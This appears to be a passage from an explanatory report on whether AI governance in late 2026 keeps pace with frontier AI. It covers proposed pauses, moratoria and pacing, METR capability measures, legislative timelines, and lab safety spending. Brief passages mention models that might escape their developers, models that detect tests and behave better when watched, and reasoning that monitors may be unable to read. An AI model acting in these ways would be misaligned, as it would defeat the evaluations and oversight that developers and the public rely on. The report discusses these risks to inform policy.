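# Whether the governance of AI keeps pace with its development, and the argument over slowing down

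## What governance means here, and what people mean by slowing down

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked for a law setting a speed limit on the use of AI to build better AI. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the leaders of its rival OpenAI called a few hours later for limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Neither company wants to stop, two members of Congress want a permanent ban on the most powerful systems, and President Trump has resisted new federal oversight. The dispute is therefore over how fast a few companies should make AI more capable, and who should decide.

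AI governance covers the ways people try to keep AI safe and fair, from a company's own principles to criminal law. The argument about speed concerns one small part of AI, the frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability to date. The companies that build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. People who propose slowing down want to slow the development of the next, stronger model. If that development stopped tomorrow, ordinary users would notice little at first. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that ChatGPT and Claude would work exactly as they do today, and that nobody is close to exhausting what present models can do.

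### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model begins as a very large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, which at first encode nothing useful. In pretraining, engineers run enormous amounts of text, code and other data through the network, and a program adjusts the weights little by little to improve its predictions of what comes next. The model's basic abilities come from this stage, which UA.News describes as the most expensive and time-consuming. This stage also produces the trained weights, which are the thing most worth stealing because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without its maker's safeguards.

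In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a fault in a program. A scoring procedure grades each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to favour the kinds of attempts that scored well. This helps turn a predictor of text into an assistant that can carry out long jobs. Some of the work on alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend) also happens at this stage, but not all of it. Anthropic is revising both its reinforcement-learning tasks and its pretraining data to improve alignment, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

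Staff then use the model inside the company, out of public view, often to write code and run experiments for its successor. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The figure is the company's own, and volume of code is a poor measure of research progress, but the increase explains why so many people now talk about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. The process counts as full when no human takes part. Anthropic does not claim to have reached that point and does not regard it as inevitable.

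Release comes last, when customers get access through an app or connect their own software to the model. A model can do damage before release, which is when people used to the regulation of cars and drugs tend to expect a safety check. Rodriguez notes that once a model exists, hackers could steal it, and a capable enough model might try to escape on its own. Amodei therefore wants companies to assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model, when they start using it internally, and before they release it.

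Proposals to slow down apply to different stages of AI development, and a company can slow one stage while speeding up another. Anthropic moved the start of its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027, but Mynavi News reports that smaller research projects continue. A legal limit on compute, the computing power that goes into a single model, would apply to training runs. Requiring government approval before release would leave every earlier stage unchanged. The Italian site Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* notes that Anthropic kept announcing increasingly powerful models after Amodei first called for slower progress in September.

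### The layers of governance

Published principles are the easiest form of governance for a company to adopt. In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) than build it in a way that surrenders humanity's control over its own future. The promise is strongly worded, but it includes no test that an outsider could use to tell whether OpenAI had broken it.

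Ethics and safety teams put a company's principles into practice by looking for bias, testing models for dangerous abilities, studying alignment and designing safeguards. Management decides how large these teams are. In recent months Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (the running of trained models). It is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News, but could move them all back just as quickly.

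A safety framework is a company's published rulebook on which capabilities require which safeguards. It sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must show certain safeguards before going further. Anthropic sorts its models into safety levels modelled on the biosafety levels that determine which laboratories may handle flu and which may handle Ebola. Rodriguez objects that each company sets its own thresholds, grades its own models and can change the thresholds whenever it likes. In 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to allow weaker requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

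The office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, has collected AI companies' past promises about what they would do if their models outgrew their safeguards. Meta said it would "stop development", OpenAI said it would "halt further development", and Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay deployment. The senator's office says none of them has taken meaningful steps to act on these promises. That now looks too harsh for OpenAI and Anthropic, because both held back training in the autumn of 2026. But each company alone decided when to stop and when to resume.

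Outside evaluation is done by people whom the company does not employ. They may only test a model around the time of its release. The most involved are embedded evaluators, independent assessors with employee-like access. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes a plan that would give them offices, access badges and company laptops. Six researchers from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, have had this kind of access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico. Access does not give evaluators authority over the company's decisions. OpenAI released its flagship model Astra in September 2026 even though, according to Rodriguez, the researchers who ran the safety tests had told the company they could not say whether the model was safe.

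Law is the layer that can bind a company against its will. In the United States the states have so far led, as *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) points out, while Congress has done little. Many of the laws now proposed would make one of the other layers compulsory. Amodei wants Congress to require embedded evaluators, audits and safety standards that get stricter as models become more capable, and Anthropic already does some of this voluntarily. According to UA.News, he wants a law because only a law can make all companies comply.

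### Ethics and safety as two communities

People working in these layers come from two communities with different worries. The AI ethics community worries mostly about harms AI already does, or that follow from who owns it: biased decisions about jobs, loans and policing; the loss or worsening of work; surveillance; and the concentration of wealth and power in a few firms. The AI safety community worries about misuse, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon made with a model's help, and about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they can no longer correct it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, takes his examples of danger from the safety side, where he has worked since 2016.

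The two communities have long competed for attention. Ethics researchers often complain that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Safety researchers answer that nobody can learn by trial and error from a catastrophe. MyJoyOnline's *Questions mount over what an AI 'slowdown' would look like* describes a similar disagreement around the first AI safety summit, which its writer attended at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The summit dealt with the gravest threats imaginable. The writer recalls that many people at the time thought these threats were close to science fiction and saw job losses and cheating in exams as the real problems, but many of them now seem less sure. This is one reporter's impression, but it is consistent with the new prominence of safety worries in 2026.

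The difference affects how much a slowdown would help. If every lab stopped training stronger models, a biased recruitment tool would still reject the same applicants, so someone mainly concerned about that tool has more to gain from rules on how employers use AI. But a strict law against discrimination would do little about a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

Still, the two communities agree on a lot. People in both want independent scrutiny of AI companies and rules with legal force. Both also fear concentrated power, whether it is held by a few rich owners or by a few people in command of a superintelligence. Some politicians no longer separate the two agendas. In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, Sanders covers the economy, politics, warfare, emotional wellbeing and the environment, along with the fear that a superintelligent AI could replace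 humans in control of the planet. Public concern about AI's environmental impact has grown quickly. A poll cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) found that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about it, up from 41% a year before. The term "ethics governance" covers the concerns of both communities.

### Pause, moratorium, pacing, prohibition

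After Amodei's first call for a slowdown in September, the technology commentator Ed Zitron told MyJoyOnline that "nobody has given a substantive explanation of what 'slowdown' means". He had a point, since people use the word for at least four different things.

A pause is a temporary stop to some stated activity. In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is also a pause, although Amodei writes in the same essay that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". These positions are consistent because he postponed one training run at one company but rejects a stop to AI development in general.

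A moratorium is a pause that binds a whole field or country, by agreement or by law. In September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, unveiled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would impose a moratorium on advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running and had set clear rules and procedures for reviewing models. The 2023 open letter that most people call the pause letter also asked for a moratorium in this sense, since its signatories wanted every lab to stop.

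Pacing means choosing how fast frontier capability grows, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic's new waiting period is a small example. When the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Its researchers will study the model during that time, and if they find it safe for internal use, they may use it for security and safety work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time, and that Amodei would like the law to require one of roughly 60 to 90 days. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* uses "pacing" more broadly, for any intentional slowing of AI development, which would include pauses. Scholars of technology law also have an older phrase, the "pacing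 problem", for the tendency of law to fall behind technology, which is unrelated to Amodei's proposal.

A prohibition has no planned end. The bill by Sanders and Casar contains one alongside its moratorium. It would permanently ban developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison for some violations. The ban's scope depends on how superintelligence is defined. The Los Angeles Times describes it as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' summary sets a lower bar for ability, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. An AI that only matched people at most office work might well fall under the ban. OpenAI's proposal resembles a prohibition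 with an adjustable limit, since its leaders want a ceiling on superintelligence that rises as confidence in safety grows.

"Moratorium" has two further meanings in American politics, and both cause confusion. It has meant a ban on state AI laws, in the fight over whether federal law should override them, which would restrict regulators rather than developers. It has also meant a halt to building data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. The draft text of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of new ones until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Labs could keep training models in existing data centres, but the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, still describes the bill as a "reasonable pause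 to the development of AI".

### The range of positions

The table places people by what they have publicly proposed or backed.

| Position | What it means for frontier models | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | Build faster, with no deliberate slowing | Donald Trump |
| Continue with ordinary regulation | Companies set their own speed, under rules and oversight | Gavin Newsom, Wes Moore |
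| Pace | Development goes on, at a speed that safety work can match | Dario Amodei, Sam Altman |
| Pause until safety is shown | Development or building stops until protections exist | Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez |
| Prohibit | Nobody may ever build superintelligence | Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar |

Trump said in September, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Newsom, the governor of California, has signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Moore, the governor of Maryland, has announced a plan to regulate AI. Either might accept something stronger. The table lists Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, as co-sponsor of the data-centre bill, an indirect way of stopping development. Sanders belongs in the same row, but Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) also calls him the first prominent American politician to seek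 an outright ban on superintelligence. Casar repeated that demand within hours of Amodei's November essay, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Altman's position is the least settled. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote, "I love technological acceleration, but I love people more."

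Pacing and a pause until safety is shown are more alike than their supporters' rhetoric suggests. Amodei would let the authorities block the training of a model that fell short of the safety standards for its level of capability, which would in effect pause its developer until the model met them. The difference is that under Amodei's plan development continues until a model fails a standard, whereas those who want a pause would stop first and let the labs resume once the protections were in place.

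## How far rules and oversight lag behind AI capabilities

Supporters of pacing and supporters of a pause both believe that governance has fallen behind AI and needs time to catch up. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei compared legislators to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree, and worried that policymakers' early moves were "at least a year out of step" with the technology. His estimate is a guess, and his company, Anthropic, builds the technology. Scholars complained that law was slow long before Anthropic existed, and they have two quite different explanations for it.

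### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

In 1980 the British historian of science David Collingridge described what is called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology*. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his premise that social consequences "cannot be predicted early in the life of the technology". Nobody therefore knows enough at that stage to write good rules. Once people use the technology widely, its effects are plain, but by then companies, workers and customers depend on it and resist controls, and regulators lack the power to impose them.

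In 2011, the legal scholar Gary Marchant and his co-authors described the pacing problem, in which technologies develop faster and faster while legislatures are gridlocked, agencies take years to change a rule, and courts are slower still. This leaves some problems under outdated rules and others under none.

A faster legislature would help a lot with the pacing problem but little with Collingridge's dilemma, because it would pass rules sooner without knowing more about the technology's effects. Either account could be wrong. Collingridge's would be weakened by a case in which officials foresaw a new technology's harms, or imposed strict controls on an industry that was already rich and popular. A law passed before the harm occurred, or an old law that worked well for a new technology, would count against the pacing problem.

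Regulators have sometimes caught up with a technology after it was already widespread. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on forty years of environmental and safety regulation, describes how they let millions of polluting cars onto the road before requiring anyone to clean them up. They later caught up, partly because the pollutants were familiar even when the technology was new. Nuclear power was Collingridge's strongest example of his dilemma, yet the United States has had one large-scale commercial reactor failure, at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the projected number of deaths from its radiation is zero. The article attributes this record to layers of backup in equipment and training, and to the small number of plants, run by competent organisations. Collingridge might not have objected, since according to *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience* (2010),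 he criticised the dilemma himself and proposed ways to keep a technology controllable.

Frontier AI shares one of these advantages, since only a few companies build frontier models and an inspector would know which ones to visit. In other respects it looks harder to govern. The law-review article lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the risks that societies manage badly, which fairly describes a general-purpose model. Aviation and nuclear engineers also learned from years of running stable designs, whereas the labs replace their best models every few months. Late regulation works only where the damage is reversible. Cleaner cars eventually cleared the air, but a pathogen built with a model's help would still exist after the law caught up.

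### The capability clock

The best-known measure of AI's speed is the time horizon. METR, the testing non-profit, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model has a one-half chance of success. If β were 1, the model would succeed a third of the time on tasks twice as long as its horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, not how long the model works, and it doesn't mean that the model can do every two-hour task.

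In January 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In spring 2026, it estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

METR previously estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a new set of tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days using the old set. Much of the difference came from rescoring the same models. The scores for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning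 made up a sizeable share of compute spending.

That slowdown is hard to find in METR's newest results, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models did much worse on tasks whose answers no program can check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

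Two statistical checks suggest that the trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on LessWrong, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

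In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take them 30. A model's time horizon can therefore rise quickly over that range. Raising it from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, so equal multiples on METR's chart do not represent equal amounts of progress.

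The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability without using human timings. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. It uses a statistical model to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how able each AI model is, so it can compare models that never took the same test. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Recent growth is about 14 points a year. Epoch set the scale by assigning scores to two reference models, so it has no natural zero, and only differences between scores are meaningful, not ratios. GPT-6 Astra's score is about a third higher than GPT-4's, but this does not mean it is a third more capable.

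The technologist Ramez Naam thinks these measures are misleading about what AI can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the jobs are messier and the tasks AI can handle are far shorter. He finds that the length of tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. His argument is strongest against forecasts that AI will soon do years of human work unaided. But his OpenAI data cover only a few months, and he uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has not published figures of the same quality.

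METR's findings from inside Anthropic point the other way. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The estimate rests on tasks that are easy to check, which is what Naam complains about, and nobody has a good measure of how quickly capability is growing on other tasks.

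### The legal clock

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious AI law so far, and its timetable shows how long it takes to legislate on AI. The table compares its main dates with those of three American state laws.

| Date | What happened or is due |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for makers of general-purpose models |
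| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 |
| 2026 | Illinois passes SB 315 |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones the Act's duties for high-risk uses |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect |
| December 2027 | EU duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit |
| August 2028 | EU duties begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

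About 63 months passed between the first draft of the law and the day the Commission could first fine a maker of general-purpose models. If AI's time horizon, the length of task it could manage, doubled every seven months throughout, it doubled nine times in that period and grew roughly 500-fold. The result depends heavily on the doubling time, though. If that fell to METR's figure of 131 days from the start of 2023, the same period includes nearly 13 doublings, and the growth is around 7,500-fold.

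Neither number measures how much more dangerous AI became. A longer horizon does not make a biased recruitment tool more biased. Harm depends on who can use a model, what they want to do with it and how well its targets defend themselves. Danger may also change little over several doublings, then jump when a model can carry out a whole cyberattack. The factor also leaves out changes to the law while the technology was advancing. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, but lawmakers added them during the negotiations, after ChatGPT had shown they were needed.

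The postponement may matter more than the headline factor. Europe's duties for high-risk uses were due in August 2026 for areas such as hiring and credit, but the technical standards that companies would have followed were not ready. The duties now start more than six and a half years after the proposal. They address the harms that the AI ethics community worries about most, so the longest wait is for protection against older and better-understood problems. This fits the pacing problem much better than Collingridge's dilemma, because ignorance about biased hiring did not delay the rules.

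### The United States in December 2026

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and states have moved first. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are transparency laws that broadly require developers of the largest models to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei, whose company supported all three, says disclosure seemed the most useful legal requirement in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew what form the risks would take. He now considers it insufficient. In the June essay he asked for rules like those for aircraft, with mandatory outside testing for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and government power to block a release.

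The technology industry wants federal law to pre-empt, or override, state AI laws so that companies face one set of rules instead of fifty. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the trade association's count that states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. The association also says pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, but that figure rests on its own assumptions. Its practical complaint about inconsistent rules is better founded. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the association's head, Matt Schruers, argued at a debate on 1 December that such rules burden small businesses most. His examples included states that require online services to check ages while restricting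 the personal data they would need to do it.

Attempts to pre-empt state AI laws through legislation have mostly failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces the administration's later attempts by other routes. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed treating some state laws as already overridden. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, maintains that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws. No court had settled the matter by the end of November.

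The pressure still worked in some states. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 law in May 2026, while Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it, and Butler's group says the new version drops important testing requirements. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring public safety plans and incident reports from the largest developers. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts how the bill cleared a House committee without dissent, drew a hostile letter from the White House and died in the state senate. These cases fit neither theory of the lag very well. Utah's politicians knew what they wanted to regulate, had the power to do it, and moved fairly fast until the federal government talked them out of it.

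Congress may finally act in 2027. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a House draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the override. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at the December debate. If AI time horizons doubled every seven months, as METR's earlier estimate had it, they would grow about 35-fold in three years.

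The draft led to a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, it would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As introduced in July, it would also have barred states from imposing their own requirements on developers for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. In November Trahan proposed making the federal requirements a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, she may go ahead without Obernolte, and her new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement. Democrats won both chambers in November, but their 56 Senate seats fall short of the 60 votes most bills need, and President Trump could veto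 whatever passes.

Until then the main federal instruments are voluntary. A June 2026 order set up a scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release. The government has kept the framework for these reviews private, and Nolan reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that smaller labs are unhappy about it. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the government to publish the framework, arguing in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress could hardly write good rules for frontier AI without seeing it.

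On 29 September the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee review the results. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

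The AI accord now has dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and would aim to hold the first board reviews by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Hiring auditors within three months of signing would be far faster than any legislature could act. The companies can move this quickly because they wrote no penalty into the deal and each can choose its own auditor.

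### Principles and report cards

Ethical principles are even quicker to produce than an accord, and organisations have produced many. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena surveyed 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines from governments, companies and other bodies. Transparency, fairness, avoiding harm and responsibility each appeared in more than half, but no principle appeared in all 84. The guidelines also differed widely on what the shared principles meant and how to put them into practice.

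Critics doubt that such documents change behaviour. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that medicine can rely on principles because doctors have a common aim, professional norms and legal duties to their patients, all of which AI developers lack. Limited experimental evidence also supports the critics. In 2018 Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave software engineers and students ethical dilemmas from their field, after telling some of them to consider the code of ethics of the main computing society. The code made no significant difference to their answers. The experiment is weak evidence about companies that fire people for breaking their rules, because participants were only asked to read a code once, but it does suggest that publishing principles achieves very little by itself.

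The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the 2023 pause letter, tries to measure what companies do in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, independent experts graded eight companies in six areas, using evidence the institute had gathered on 35 indicators from public documents and a questionnaire to the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ overall, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got grades in the D range. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI as capable as people or more so. The institute wants AI to slow down, and its grades partly reward openness, so a careful but secretive company would look worse than it is. The grades also predate the training pauses of autumn 2026. Still, after years of published commitments, the eight companies had little to show on the risk that their own leaders call the gravest.

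### When the tests fall behind

Nearly every rule so far depends on finding out what a model can do, and that is becoming harder. A test stops being informative once models solve almost all of it. METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its earlier tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues state in the full title of their November update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

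Longer tasks help for a while, but somebody has to build them and pay skilled people to attempt them. Testers are also in short supply. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR tracks its results, warns that limited capacity will delay some measurements until well after a model's release and may prevent others entirely.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the best estimate of Astra's time horizon at anywhere from eight minutes to an hour when it solves puzzles without first writing out its reasoning. This ability matters for oversight because people can monitor reasoning only if they can read it. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all the puzzles, so the test could not measure its limit precisely. Even the low end exceeds the same project's earlier median forecast, which was that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

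A model may also be able to distinguish a test from ordinary use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models about 1,000 transcripts and asked them to identify which came from evaluations and which from ordinary use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1, the best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by an international group of experts, warns that models now make this distinction more often than before. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave with customers.

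This is a serious problem for Amodei's comparison with aircraft. An inspector can check a wing against known physics, and the wing behaves the same whether or not it is being inspected. A law requiring tests before release could take effect in time and still protect nobody if those tests no longer worked.

### The case for some delay

Much of the lag may be beneficial, because early rules can address the wrong problems. Amodei offers evidence from his own company, whose voluntary safety framework is far easier to change than a statute. He writes that if future models face a fixed list of requirements, measures that turn out to matter very little are likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. The 95% is more a figure of speech than a measurement, and companies have an obvious interest in flexible rules. But the AI Act's first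 draft had the same flaw, since it left out the general-purpose models that now dominate the debate.

Existing law also covers some AI activity. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of leading AI companies under its ordinary powers over unfair and deceptive practices, and the law firm Baker Botts expects the agency to compel testimony and documents. A White House task force is studying how far existing liability law, which lets victims sue companies that fail to take reasonable care, could apply to AI.

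These tools work best for harms that someone has already suffered and can trace to a defendant. They are no help after a catastrophe that bankrupts the company responsible or leaves nobody to sue. Amodei wants safety regulation as well as liability. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic's precautions are woefully inadequate, but he agrees with Amodei here, writing in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that liability is vital but is not enough alone because the incentives are misaligned.

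The best argument for delay is that regulators learn from watching a technology in use, as they did with cars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the choice as an evidence dilemma, in which governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, and governments that wait for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. This is Collingridge's dilemma without the industry lobbying that makes later regulation harder. It gives no general reason to prefer waiting, because a useless form does far less harm than an epidemic. It is a reason to prefer rules that are easy to reverse and that produce evidence, such as California's current requirement to report incidents.

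Waiting is worthwhile only if someone learns something in the meantime, and in the United States much of the learning happens in private. The framework for examining models before release is still secret. Anthropic let METR study unreleased models and internal data for eleven weeks, which few companies would have done, but then removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers speed up. Infobae notes that anyone who wants to know whether Anthropic's progress has almost doubled has to rely on METR's judgment more than METR thinks ideal.

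## How much AI labs devote to ethics and safety work

Much of the governance described so far depends on the labs' own ethics and safety teams, which critics often say have too few people and too little computing power. The complaint is plausible, but the labs publish very little that would settle it, and whether it is right depends heavily on what counts as safety work and what that work is compared with.

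### What a proportional share could mean

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, invent an AI company to show what published accounts of compute might look like. It uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 4% for other research, 4% for programs that screen customers' requests for misuse, and most of the remainder to serve customers. If all the other research is safety work, the same company could report safety's share as 4% of its total compute, 8% of the total if it counts the screening programs, or 6% of its research compute.

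Counting staff could give a fourth answer, because training experiments use enormous amounts of compute, while a safety researcher may spend the day reading transcripts of a model's behaviour. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic qualified its own figures by noting that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power. A lab might therefore have 15% of its researchers and 5% of its research compute on safety and still give its safety researchers all the compute they need. But the same numbers would also fit a lab that repeatedly refuses its safety team's requests for compute, which is what people at OpenAI described in 2024.

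Measuring safety spending as a share of revenue makes a fast-growing company look careless even if its safety budget is growing too. Comparing spending with risk would be most useful, but nobody has a unit for risk. If a company doubles its safety staff in the year its models become able to carry out cyberattacks, its safety work may still have fallen behind the risk. How much a company should spend also depends on what the next dollar would achieve, which economists have tried to model.

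Another approach is to compare progress instead of effort. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how researchers spend their time, and whether automating research speeds up capabilities more than safety. A lab could devote a steady tenth of its research to safety, and safety could still fall behind capabilities if AI agents were better at writing training code than at judging whether a model is honest. METR's November results suggest this is a real possibility, since models did much worse on tasks whose answers no program can check.

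### Safety work that also improves the product

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, published a way to train a model on people's judgments of which of two outputs was better. They wanted AI systems to pursue goals that nobody knew how to write down as a formula. In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to its language models, and people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method then helped make ChatGPT hugely popular. A lab could reasonably count that research as either safety work or product development.

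Ethics work can also be hard to separate from product development. A team that gets speech recognition to work for people with strong regional accents makes the product fairer and also attracts new customers. Safety benchmarks can make the distinction even less clear. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues compared models' scores on these benchmarks with their general ability and found that the two often rose together. A lab could therefore report progress on such a benchmark when it had only built a better model.

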